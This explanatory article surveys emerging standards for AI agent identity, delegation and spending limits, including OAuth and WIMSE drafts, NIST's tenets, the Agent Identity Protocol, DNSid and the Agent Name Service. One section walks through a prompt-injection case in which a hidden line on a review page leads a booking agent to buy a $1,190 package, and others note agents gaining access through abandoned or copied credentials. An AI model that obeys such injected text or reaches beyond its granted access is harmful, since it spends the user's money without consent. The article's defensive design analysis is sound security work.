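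Services can also subscribe to one another's security warnings through a standard called the Shared Signals Framework. If the traveller's account shows signs of theft, for example, her authorisation server can alert the booking company, which must stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. The agent may already have bought the non-refundable package by then. Loss of access is the only consequence the draft provides for, and it does not address liability. For now, consumers' legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules, payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told an October 2026 conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

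### How much of it already exists

The basic parts of OAuth, the certificates and SPIFFE are in wide use, and NIST agrees that organisations can issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens today. Other parts are unfinished. The WIMSE architecture has gone through eight revisions since April 2024, and API Evangelist found that none of the group's work had yet become an RFC, the IETF's finished form of publication. Kasselman and colleagues themselves include "some emergent specifications" among their materials. Their claim is sound if read as a preference for extending existing work, but a company could not buy the whole system ready-made.

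Hushmesh, a firm developing an alternative, raises a fundamental objection in a comment. It argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the company that runs it, whether in its staff, machines or handling of keys. A credential from the assistant company is only as good as those arrangements, and if the booking agent passes the job on, the hotel must rely on two companies' arrangements. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links that would let outsiders verify such dependencies. The objection has little force inside a single company, where SPIFFE was developed and one security team controls everything. It is stronger for the Lisbon trip, because the draft gives the hotel no way to judge a trust domain it has never dealt with.

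### Naming the software or the running copy

If the assistant company runs 10,000 copies of its agent at once, the copies could share one identifier or have one each. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this question in a joint session at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that OAuth's users have never been very precise about whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or one instance of it.

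OAuth developed alongside apps, and a user who lets a calendar app read their email is approving the product, whichever phone it runs on. By contrast, WIMSE's charter, according to API Evangelist, covers identity at run time and explicitly excludes the identity of software as such. The July draft combines the two approaches by putting the agent's workload identifier in OAuth's client_id field. It requires the identifier to be unique and stable for as long as the workload identity lasts, but this requirement does not determine how many running copies one workload identity may cover.

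If all 10,000 copies share an identifier, the booking company can recognise the product and set one policy for it, but it can't block a misbehaving copy without blocking the other 9,999. Separate identifiers let the company block a single copy and let an investigator tell which copy placed an order. But the company then sees many identifiers it has never seen before, some belonging to subagents that exist for only a few seconds.

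In *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), Carleton, who works at Anthropic, applies the AIMS framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Every agent gets its own opaque identifier, which reveals nothing by itself and which the platform never reassigns. The platform signs for its agents with an issuer specific to each customer, and the receiving service decides once whether to trust that issuer. The service could then block a single agent that causes trouble or, if the trouble continues, everything from that customer.

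Flanagan thinks the right identifier depends on what it is for, and that some services may not need to identify the agent at all. A service can verify that an agent has authority to book a room without learning who gave it that authority. She worries most about lasting identifiers that let different services combine their data. An airline might learn that an agent is looking for a flight that suits a passenger's medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview the passenger's employer doesn't know about. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible in tokens, but the logs in their design need stable identifiers to trace a task across services, which also make people easier to track.

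### NIST's consultation

In February 2026, NIST put many of the same questions to industry in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to tie its actions back to a person's approval, and whether its identity details should be permanent or last only for a task. It planned for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to build working examples from commercial products. The first phase was limited to agents inside an enterprise and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not have covered the booking company's problem.

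NIST's concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's report on a talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work. Galluzzo said more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than wanted more radical change. This is encouraging for the IETF draft, but the concept paper had itself proposed OAuth and SPIFFE, which probably attracted people who work with them. NIST decided to cover consumer agents as well as enterprise ones.

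NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use for AI.) The August post on shared passwords also drew on the comments. FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration in which agents would help develop and run software.

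On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three colleagues followed with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a NIST paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity that is separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, its operator should involve humans when the stakes are higher, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. These requirements are close to those in the IETF draft, which also uses the term "Agent Identity Management System". NIST says current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans to address this through demonstrations and a practice guide.

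### A valid token and someone else's instruction

Suppose the assistant company follows all of this advice. Its agent reads hotel reviews, and one page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to book a particular package for $1,190. The model treats the line as an instruction, and the agent places the order. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text it reads as if the user had written it. The agent signs with its real key and presents a real token, so the booking company has no reason to refuse. The token proves only that the traveller let this agent make bookings, so the company cannot use it to check whether she asked for this one.

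Keeping credentials away from the model does not help here, because the program will sign whatever request the hidden line leads the model to choose. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, concludes that limits on an agent should be enforced outside the model, since injected text can override any instruction inside it. The obvious way to do this is to give the agent narrow permissions. A token that covers one booking of up to $1,200 prevents the hidden line from making the agent buy the $1,900 package or read the traveller's email, but the line can still steer her to the $1,190 package. NIST also warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or use an abandoned credential to gain more access.

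Under the draft, an authorisation server can send a notification to the traveller's phone and wait for her to approve the purchase. If she clicks to approve in the agent's own window, the agent must still turn that approval into a grant issued by the authorisation server. If the notification showed the hotel and the price, and she read it, she might notice something was wrong. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing notification standard fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task.

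People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the victim approves one. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a face-verification company, told the same October conference that some people already have over a hundred agents working for them. If a hundred agents each asked for approval five times a day, their owner would get 500 requests, about one a minute over an eight-hour day. Forrest worries that a service cannot tell from a passkey or password whether a person or an agent gave the approval, and iProov has released open-source software that can require a live face. This check would show that a person was present, but not that they had read the request. The Agent Payments Protocol is designed to provide firmer proof of what a buyer intended.

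Operators can also keep checking an agent after granting it access. A reader commenting on NIST's August post pointed out that an agent may switch tools or find another route to its goal, and that each authorisation can be valid while the whole task drifts from what the user wanted. The draft recommends comparing events across agents and services to detect unexpected sequences of actions. This should work best against conspicuous abuse, such as an agent suddenly downloading a customer database, but a $1,190 hotel booking by a travel-booking agent would not stand out.

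None of these measures checks where an instruction came from. Booth and colleagues list this as an area to explore, and propose tracking which inputs came from the user and which from other sources, so that a service can consider this before allowing an action. But a model processes all its input together, and its output does not show which input prompted it. A cautious service could require confirmation whenever an agent has read untrusted text before placing an order, but an agent that books travel has to read such text for almost every trip, so almost every booking would need confirmation.

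## The Agent Identity Protocol

The IETF draft on agent authentication works best when one agent deals with one service. The Lisbon booking went wrong when the assistant passed the job to another company's agent and the spending limit did not go with it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a token that carries such limits along with the job. Each agent that handles the token can tighten the limits, and any service that receives it can check them. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol and is unrelated to the Accountable Internet Protocol of 2008.

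### Why several steps are harder for OAuth

Suppose the traveller plans another trip and gives her assistant 800 euros. The assistant hires a hotel agent and a flight agent from two other companies, and the hotel agent buys a room on a reservation site. OAuth works well for the first step, in which the traveller authorises her assistant. But only the authorisation server can issue a token with narrower permissions, so the assistant has to go back to it for every agent it hires, including those that exist for a few seconds. Each company also has its own authorisation server, which accepts another company's tokens only if the two companies have arranged this in advance.

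When an agent exchanges one OAuth token for another, the new token can still name both the user and the acting agent, as Otsuka and colleagues note. Prakash therefore overstates the problem in saying that the new token holds no record of the original grant. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a problem statement for the IETF's WIMSE group, describes the weakness more precisely. A service can't tell from an exchanged token whether each agent passed on no more than it received, or whether any agent along the way changed the user's name. It has to trust the server that issued the token, which is reasonable inside one company but not for a reservation site that doesn't know the assistant's server.

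### Macaroons and Biscuit

The idea that a token's holder could restrict it without asking the issuer is older than AI agents. Arnar Birgisson and five co-authors introduced macaroons, a kind of token built for this purpose, in 2014. The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key *k* and uses it to compute a tag over the grant. The tag is an HMAC, a hash that only someone with the key can compute:

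T₀ = HMAC(*k*, grant)

To add a restriction r₁, such as "hotels only", the holder uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, r₁)

The holder passes on the grant, the restriction r₁ and T₁, but keeps T₀. The next holder can add r₂ in the same way. Nobody further along can remove r₁, because that requires T₀, which they have no practical way to recover from T₁. The issuing service knows *k*, so it can recompute every tag and compare the last with the tag on the token.

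Checking a macaroon therefore requires the same secret as making one, and Prakash objects that anyone who can check one could also forge one. This isn't a problem for a company that checks only its own tokens, but a hotel and an airline would be unwise to share a key. A Google DeepMind paper on delegation between AI agents also builds on macaroons, but Prakash says it didn't include a working protocol.

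Biscuit, a newer token format, replaces the shared secret with digital signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks, and each block's signature ties it to the one before. Anyone with the first signer's public key can check the whole series, but cannot forge it. The holder writes restrictions in Datalog, a small logic language, as rules such as "the budget must be at most 50 cents".

Prakash's protocol defines how to find an agent's public key and how to attach a token to an MCP or A2A request. It relies on Biscuit for the cryptography, but Biscuit does not define either of these steps, so two companies could both use Biscuit tokens and still be unable to accept each other's.

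### How a chain grows

A long-lived agent has a name under its operator's web domain. A file at that address lists its public keys, the date the file expires and how far its authority may be delegated. A sub-agent that exists for one task needs no file, because its public key serves as its name. For the hotel booking, the protocol works as follows:

1. The traveller's system writes and signs the first block. It contains the permitted tools, the budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default.
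2. The assistant adds a block for the hotel agent and signs it with its own key. The block names both agents, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. The assistant doesn't need to contact the traveller's system or an authorisation server.
3. The hotel agent attaches the chain to its request. It can do this in an MCP call, an A2A task or an ordinary web request.
4. The reservation site looks up the first signer's public key and checks every signature. It then checks that no block widens the one before it, that the chain is not too long, that it has not expired, and that it covers the requested tool.
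5. After the job, the hotel agent may add a final block with a hash of the result and the cost.

Prakash illustrates this with a research task. A person's system lets an orchestrating agent use search and email for 30 minutes, with a budget of $5. The orchestrator delegates only search and $1 of the budget to a specialist, giving "research query: climate policy trends" as the reason. The specialist calls a search tool and reports spending three cents.

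The check in step 4 enforces attenuation. If Sᵢ is the set of things the agent at step *i* may do and tᵢ is the time its authority ends, every delegation must satisfy

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ  and  tᵢ₊₁ ≤ tᵢ

so the last agent in the chain can never do more, or act for longer, than the traveller allowed. The budget follows the same pattern: each ceiling must be no higher than the one before.

Software can check whether one set of permissions falls within another only if both use the same terms. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from different companies. If the assistant's block permits "travel" and the hotel agent's block permits "book_room", software can't determine whether the second is narrower. The protocol's standard rules compare lists of tool names, so companies must first agree on those names.

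The chain is better evidence than the logs that the IETF draft requires, because it preserves the traveller's limit and shows that the limit reached the seller. The final block is weaker evidence, because in it the agent that did the work reports on itself. The agent that hired it or an outside auditor can check the result and countersign, but the protocol does not require this.

### Speed, size and simulated attacks

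Prakash wrote two versions of the software, in the programming languages Python and Rust, and measured how the chain grows with each delegation.

| Delegations | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Time to check, Python | Time to check, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
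| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Even the longest of these chains fits easily within the 8 kilobytes that web servers commonly allow for a request's headers. A single step can also use a compact token of 356 bytes, which code written in Rust can check in 0.049 milliseconds. Nobody can add blocks to a compact token, so the issuer has to issue a new token to start a chain.

In a test with real web requests, a chained token added 0.18 milliseconds to a tool call that took 0.30 without one. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, in which one agent delegated to another, the protocol took 2.35 of an average 2,749 milliseconds, less than a tenth of one per cent. The language model accounted for nearly all the rest. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so the figures leave out the time a service needs to fetch a public key over the Internet. Fetching the key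 would probably take longer than the cryptography, though a service can store it for next time.

The security test used six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times. The attacker used a tool outside the grant, delegated too many times, presented an expired token, used the wrong key, left the reason for a delegation blank, or altered the token. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped every kind except the extra delegation and the blank reason.

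The result is less impressive than it sounds. Repeating the same attack 100 times against a fixed rule shows little more than trying it once, and ordinary tokens missed two kinds of attack because they have no rules covering them. An agent can also satisfy the rule against blank reasons by writing "task". The test does show that the software applies its own rules correctly. In 100 further tests, both versions rejected every attempt to add tools, raise the budget or extend the expiry time.

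Prakash also compares the protocol with ten alternatives on seven properties and finds that only the protocol has all seven. Prakash both designed the protocol and chose the properties, so this is not strong evidence either. A comparison with a real OAuth system would be more useful, and Prakash lists one as a next step.

### The 800-euro budget

The traveller's system signs a grant of 800 euros, and the assistant gives the hotel agent 500 of it. (The protocol's budget field is in US dollars, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the hotel agent then tries to grant 600 to a helper of its own, the reservation site rejects the chain because 600 is more than 500, even though it is within the traveller's original 800.

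The verifier does not stop the hotel agent from buying a 600-euro room that exceeds its budget. Prakash defines the budget as a ceiling for one token, and when a request arrives, the verifier checks only that the ceiling is not negative. The reservation site must therefore itself compare the price with the ceiling and refuse the sale. If it skips the comparison, the agent can buy the room, and its chain will still be valid.

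The attenuation rule also leaves a larger gap, because it limits each delegation but not their total. The assistant can give the hotel agent and the flight agent 500 euros each, since each amount is below the 800 limit. If the agents then buy a room and a ticket for 500 each, the traveller has spent 1,000. Neither seller could have noticed, since each saw only one chain. With ten agents the total could reach 5,000. One agent could also overspend alone by using its token at two shops, because the token does not record past purchases. Prakash leaves limiting the total to whatever software runs the agents.

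The assistant could instead divide the money, with 500 for the hotel and 300 for the flight. As long as each agent buys only once, the total can't exceed 800. But if the room costs 350 and the flight 420, the airline would refuse the flight agent, even though the trip's total of 770 is within the 800 limit. Outsiders also can't check that the assistant divided the money honestly.

### Reserving money before spending it

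To enforce the total without dividing it in advance, the agents need a shared count. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, describe a protocol that keeps this count in a reservation ledger. Each payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact payment. The system computes a hash of its details, including the payer, the payee and the amount.
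2. The system checks the agent's authority and whether anyone has withdrawn it.
3. The ledger sets the money aside if enough remains.
4. The system issues a credential for this one payment, valid for seconds or minutes.
5. The payment software recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

With a total budget B, the ledger accepts a request for an amount *a* only if

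*a* ≤ B − spent − reserved

and it handles competing requests one at a time. In the traveller's case, the hotel agent's request for 500 euros leaves 300, so the ledger refuses the flight agent's request for 500. If the hotel booking falls through, the ledger releases the money.

Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a company's purchasing agent with $5,000 left for the month. It makes two simultaneous requests for $4,000 each, and the ledger approves only one. The agent isn't allowed to delegate, so the example shows how the ledger handles simultaneous requests but not how it would work across a chain of companies. The ledger could do the same for the hotel and flight agents, provided neither could pay without it.

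The main drawback is that every purchase has to wait for the ledger, so nobody can buy anything when the ledger is down. A stalled agent can also tie up money until its reservation expires. If the connection fails just after a payment, the system must check whether the payment went through before trying again, or it may pay twice.

Blackburn and colleagues publish no measurements of this, but they expect the cryptographic work for each check to stay roughly constant while operating costs grow with the number of transactions. Banks and card networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so someone has to build a connection to each one. Everyone involved must also trust the system's operator, and the white paper lists a break-in at ChainIT as a remaining risk.

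The wait seems unavoidable, because two sellers can't enforce one exact total unless the second learns of the first sale before making its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes another system that tracks shared budgets, Bounded Agents, whose guarantee likewise assumes that the system approves actions one at a time. A short wait is reasonable for flights and hotels, but for an agent that pays a few cents per search, the delay may be worse than an occasional overspend.

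### Cancelling a grant

Suppose the traveller's grant lasts 30 minutes and she cancels the trip after 10. Her system can tell the assistant to stop, but the hotel agent already has its chain, and the reservation site can check that chain without contacting her system. The hotel agent can therefore keep booking for up to 20 more minutes. No block in the chain may expire later than the one before it, so all the agents lose their authority by the time the grant expires.

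Prakash accepts this delay and recommends tokens that last less than an hour. An agent's identity file may point to a list of revoked keys, but neither version of the software requires a service to check it. A thief who copies a chain can also use it until it expires, unless the connection protects against this.

Reece describes the underlying conflict. A service that checks authority without contacting the company that granted it may miss a cancellation, while a service that asks every time slows down each request and tells that company where its agents are working. Reece's compromise is for services to store signed revocation information and refuse requests when that information is too old. Blackburn and colleagues express the test as

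current time − time of last status report ≤ allowed age

and the allowed age depends on the risk. With a limit of five minutes, the hotel agent in the example would have at most five minutes left after the cancellation instead of 20. Payments to a new recipient, or ones that nobody can reverse, require a live check.

Cancellation is more complicated when an agent has authority from several people. If the traveller's employer has also authorised the hotel agent for the trip, her cancellation should not end the employer's grant. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegation as a network of links and revokes one link at a time. An agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it.

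### One agent that nobody can verify

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports another paper's formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines verification for every agent after it. Suppose an intermediary sits between the assistant and the hotel agent, and nobody can check what software it runs. The hotel agent receives an order for two rooms and places it as received. Its signature shows that it placed the order, but not whether the traveller wanted two rooms or the intermediary added the second. The same doubt applies to every later agent, however trustworthy it is.

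Attenuation still limits the damage. If the intermediary received authority to spend 500 euros, no agent after it can have a higher limit, although repeated purchases remain a problem without a shared count. The signatures therefore restrict how much authority an untrustworthy agent can pass on, but not what it asks others to do with that authority. Prakash similarly excludes the misuse of permissions that an agent legitimately holds, and collusion between agents that stay within their limits.

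An intermediary that does not support the protocol can't add a signed block, so the reservation site must refuse the order or accept it with weaker evidence. A copied credential is harder to spot, and it lets one agent pose as another at any step. Few organisations could notice this, since only 24.4% of those in a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues had full visibility into how their agents communicate with one another.

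### Companies with no prior agreement

A reservation site that receives a chain from an unknown company needs that company's public key and needs to know whose key it is. Reece treats these as separate problems. Obtaining the key is easy, and Prakash's protocol does it by fetching a file from the company's web domain. But the file shows only that whoever published it controls the domain, not that "lisbon-travel-help" is an honest travel company, or even a company.

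The identity file also carries a signature made with the agent's own key. Prakash argues that this would expose a forged file if an attacker took over the domain, but it would do so only for a service that already knows the right key. An attacker could put a new key in the file and sign the file with it, and a service that had never seen the original would find nothing wrong.

Reece concludes that no mechanism can remove this risk, but that a service needs to take it only once. After first contact, the company can sign each new key with the previous one, so the service can check that it is still dealing with the same party. The service can also require more trust for riskier transactions, for example by accepting a refundable booking from a newcomer before a large non-refundable one. Many businesses already treat new customers this way.

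Reece's draft sets ten requirements for delegation between organisations but does not propose a protocol. Against these requirements, Prakash's design does well on attenuation and on checks that need no authorisation server. It does worse on revocation and on making an agent prove that it holds the key its authority is bound to.

A grant should also be able to require a person to approve a certain action, such as a payment above 300 euros, at the moment it happens, and no later agent should be able to remove that condition. Two projects, EMILIA and OASNT, reported their progress on this to Reece. Both can tie an approval to one exact action and prevent anyone from using it twice, but neither yet carries the condition along the delegation chain. Reece suspects that current token formats have no suitable place for it.

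*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), an IETF draft of more than 200 pages, is a separate proposal with the same name. It has the same basic rule, that a child agent may not receive a capability its parent lacks, and it also limits the length of the delegation chain. The main difference is that it relies on registries, which record agents and publish revocations. For sensitive operations, services check in real time whether anyone has revoked the agent's authority. This should stop a revoked agent sooner than waiting for Prakash's short-lived tokens to expire, but it requires a registry to be available. Singla's protocol also lets a user set a daily spending limit, though someone still has to add up the purchases.

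None of these designs helps if an agent can also get access without using its delegated authority. An assistant that logs in with the traveller's own password can spend whatever her card allows. Reece therefore assumes that the delegated authority is the only authority the agent has, and relies on the companies that run agents and the services that receive them to ensure this.

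## DNSid, the Agent Name Service and state registers

A delegation token expires within an hour or so, but the traveller may dispute her hotel bill weeks later. By then the booking agent may no longer exist, and the company that ran it may have changed its keys or sold the business. She needs a lasting record of who owned the agent when it placed the order. Several domain-name companies have offered to provide one, and some governments plan their own registers.

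### Domain names and DNSSEC

The domain name system (DNS) is the Internet's directory. It turns a name such as hotel.example into the numerical address of a computer, and it can also hold short text records about the name. The directory is a hierarchy. A central root lists the top-level domains, such as .com. A company called a registry runs each top-level domain and lists the names below it, and the holder of each name publishes its own records. Shops called registrars sell the names, and the buyer is the registrant. Ordinary DNS answers carry no signature, so an attacker who can intercept them can substitute false ones. DNSSEC, an optional extension, adds a signature at every level:

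root signs H(*pk* of .example) → .example signs H(*pk* of hotel.example) → hotel.example signs its records

A computer that has the root's public key can check the whole chain. A valid chain shows that a record came from whoever controls the name and that nobody altered it on the way. Like any signature, it does not show who controls the name or whether the record is true.

### The DNSid ownership record

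*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes giving each agent a domain name linked to an "accountable entity", the person or organisation that registered the agent, is responsible for its behaviour and can revoke its identity. The paper's example is an agent that signs a financial report, delegates some of the work and shuts down. Months later, an auditor wants to know who was responsible for the agent and which key it was using.

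To register an agent, the owner first chooses a name. The assistant company could buy a separate domain for its travel agent, or use a name under its existing domain, such as travel.assistant.example. The agent signs a challenge to prove that it holds its secret key. The owner and agent then sign an issuance entry with the agent's name, the owner's domain, both public keys and the time. The owner adds this entry to a log. Because both signatures are required, a company can't claim someone else's agent, and a fraudster's agent can't claim to belong to a well-known company. The agent's signature adds less protection when one company holds both keys, as the assistant company probably would.

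The owner also publishes a text record in DNS. Apart from a version number, it must contain six fields:

| Field | Lisbon example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| gi | assistant.example | The owner's domain |
| ek | A page on the owner's domain | Where to find the owner's public key |
| ku | A page on the agent's domain | Where to find the agent's public key |
| lr | An entry in a log | Where to find the agent's history |
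| su | A status page | Whether the agent is active, retired or revoked |
| sg | A signature | The owner's approval of the record |

The signature covers everything else in the record:

sg = Sign(*sk* of the owner, all other fields in alphabetical order)

The owner's key, which controls the agent's ownership record, must be different from the agent's key, which the agent uses to identify itself. Otherwise, a thief who stole the shared key could both forge the record and impersonate the agent.

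Ihsanullah recommends DNSSEC but does not require it. He also does not want to rely on it alone, because a registry sits above the owner in the chain and could in principle change a record without the owner's knowledge. The owner's additional signature protects against this, including at registries run by companies like Ihsanullah's employer. Without DNSSEC, an attacker who tampers with DNS answers can't forge the owner's signature, but can substitute a complete, valid record that names a different owner. The relying party must then depend on web certificates and the log to notice the swap.

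### Looking up an owner

If the booking company wants to know who owns the assistant before it accepts an order, it goes through these steps:

1. It requests the DNSid record for the agent's name and must find exactly one.
2. It fetches the owner's public key and checks the signature on the record.
3. It connects to the agent at its domain name and checks the web certificate.
4. It retrieves the issuance entry from the log and checks both signatures. If the agent has changed keys since then, the log must link the first key to the current one.
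5. It checks the status page. The agent must be active. If the page is unreachable, the result is indeterminate, and if the answer is out of date, the check fails.

Besides the DNS query and the connection to the agent, the booking company needs the owner's key, the agent's key, a log entry and a status report. It can store some of these, but it needs a recent status report for every new transaction. These checks identify only the agent's owner. DNSid relies on other protocols to make the agent sign each order, and it has no field for the traveller's $1,200 limit. When a platform runs agents for many users, the record names the platform. If the traveller and the assistant company disagree about her instructions, they can settle the dispute only by checking the company's own records.

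A lasting record depends on the log, because DNS holds only current information and whoever controls a domain today controls its pages. A common kind of transparency log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. Anyone who kept an earlier final hash can check whether the operator has since altered earlier entries.

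Ihsanullah lists the properties a log must have, including timestamps that outsiders can verify, but he leaves each type of log to be specified separately, and his proposed list of approved types starts out empty. Until it has entries, two companies can check each other's histories only if they have already agreed on a format, and DNSid is supposed to make such agreements unnecessary. The agent's owner may also choose the log. In one of Ihsanullah's examples, the log sits on the agent's own domain, so it could disappear if the business closes. He advises owners to keep an offline copy, but an owner who expects a lawsuit has little reason to do so.

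### Transfer, theft and retirement

DNSid has no procedure for transferring an agent or recovering from lost keys, and Ihsanullah leaves both to a later extension. If the assistant company sells its travel agent to a competitor, the buyer has to register it again, and the new identity starts without a history. Replacing the owner's signing key also breaks continuity, even if the owner stays the same, and relying parties may treat the agent as a new registration.

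An agent can change its own key more easily, because the old key signs the new one. But anyone who steals the old key can also sign a new one. The owner can then revoke the identity but can't get it back, so the agent loses the history that made it trustworthy.

Retirement and revocation are both permanent. An owner retires an agent that has finished its work, and its earlier signatures remain valid. Revocation is for emergencies and requires a reason, such as a stolen key or a breach of policy. Relying parties should then treat anything the agent signed during the affected period as suspect.

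This gives an owner in a dispute a convenient defence. After the traveller complains, the assistant company could revoke the agent, give key theft as the reason and blame a thief for the order. Ihsanullah says that revocation does not end responsibility for earlier actions, and he advises investigators to compare timestamps and seek outside evidence. The log would help if the company first reported a theft a day after the complaint arrived, but it can't establish whether the key was stolen.

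### Innovation Labs and Cerf's role

Ihsanullah is chief technology officer of Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-name company Identity Digital. Innovation Labs (2026) announced in June that it had submitted DNSid to the IETF. The version described here expires on 31 December 2026 and is an individual submission, meaning no working group had adopted it.

Cerf joined the project's advisory council in July. According to Domain Name Wire's *Key creator of the internet joins Innovation Labs Advisory Board*, the council has five other members, including a former technology chief of ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. Cerf's support brings attention to the project, but Ihsanullah is the draft's only listed author. In The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*, Cerf says he was drawn to the subject by the questions of what authority agents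 have, where they got it and who is accountable. DNSid deals only with the question of accountability. Cerf expects rival standards to succeed or fail on whether they work. Innovation Labs says it is already testing its own with several cloud companies, which it has not named.

### The Agent Name Service

In the Agent Name Service (ANS), an outside party checks who controls the agent's domain. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, start with the example of a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The supplier's website has a valid certificate, but an attacker may have registered a look-alike domain and obtained a certificate for it. They also describe a genuine supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model.

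Registration works as follows:

1. The operator sends a registration authority the agent's domain, its version number, at least one address where it can be reached and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The authority tests whether the operator controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a particular value there.
3. The operator receives an identity certificate for this version of the agent. It also needs an ordinary web certificate for the domain, which the authority can obtain for it.
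4. The authority records the registration in a public log, and the operator publishes the agent's details in DNS.

Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration, which the project's developer kit handles with one command. Relying parties can choose from three levels of checking. Bronze covers only the certificates, Silver compares them with DNSSEC-protected records, and Gold also checks the log.

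Basic registration solves neither of the problems that Courtney and colleagues start with. The attacker controls the look-alike domain, so it would pass the test in step 2. No one can tell from the log that the supplier has changed its model without declaring it. A monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but it does not inspect the running software.

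For the first problem, Courtney and colleagues suggest that operators add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that identifies an organisation whatever domain it uses, though the code is optional. A payment agent that knew the supplier's code could use it to reject the impostor, provided someone had checked that each registrant was entitled to the code it gave.

ANS is stricter than DNSid about changes of domain ownership. The authority rechecks control of the domain at every renewal and new version, and the monitoring service checks the public registration data for a new owner. If the domain has a new owner, the authority must revoke the old registration and record the revocation in the log. A company that moves to a new domain can keep its reputation if it has registered both domains under the same Legal Entity Identifier.

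The project also has more support than DNSid. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS, and formally welcomed it on 10 November with eleven supporting organisations. They include GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. The specification now fills seven documents, and some details may have changed since Courtney and colleagues published their draft in April. ANS has some early use in AGNTCY's directory of agents, which can check an agent's ANS identity.

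Supporters have also overstated what ANS does. The June announcement promised that users could verify an agent's permissions. But as It's FOSS explains, ANS covers only who the agent is, and the receiving system has to control what the agent may do.

### Finding an agent with DNS-AID

The assistant has to find a booking agent before it can check who runs it. DNS-AID, described in *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026), lets organisations list their agents in DNS so that assistants can find them. The search is quickest when the assistant already knows both the company and the agent, and takes longer when it knows only that the company offers hotel bookings and has to find out which agent handles them.

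Infoblox, a DNS company, developed DNS-AID, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project in May 2026 with members including Cloudflare, Equinix and GoDaddy. ANS has adopted DNS-AID's record format and adds one record that points to the log. According to Courtney and colleagues, a client uses DNS-AID to find where to connect and ANS to decide whether to trust the agent. However, ANS checks who controls a domain, which is a weaker assurance than "trust" implies.

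| | DNSid | ANS | DNS-AID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To record who owns an agent over time | To confirm who controls its domain and which version they declared | To help others find and reach it |
| Who vouches for the record | The owner | A registration authority | The organisation that lists the agent |
| Leading company | Identity Digital | GoDaddy | Infoblox |
| Status in late 2026 | Individual IETF draft, private trials | Linux Foundation project, early use | Linux Foundation project |

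### Cheap names and absent owners

A domain can cost as little as $10 a year, so if a fraudulent booking agent makes $700 from one traveller before hotels ban its name, it could buy 70 new names for a year. Buying them is also getting easier. In August 2026 GoDaddy (2026) launched a platform through which AI agents can search for and buy domains, although the account owner is supposed to keep the final say over purchases.

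Ihsanullah agrees that an agent's own name may be cheap and is not enough by itself to justify trust. He holds the owner named in the record responsible, and points out that relying parties can see how long an identity has existed. A booking company might refuse large orders from agents less than a year old. This would stop a fraudster in a hurry, but a patient one could register 70 names now and use them next year, and an honest new company would lose a year's business.

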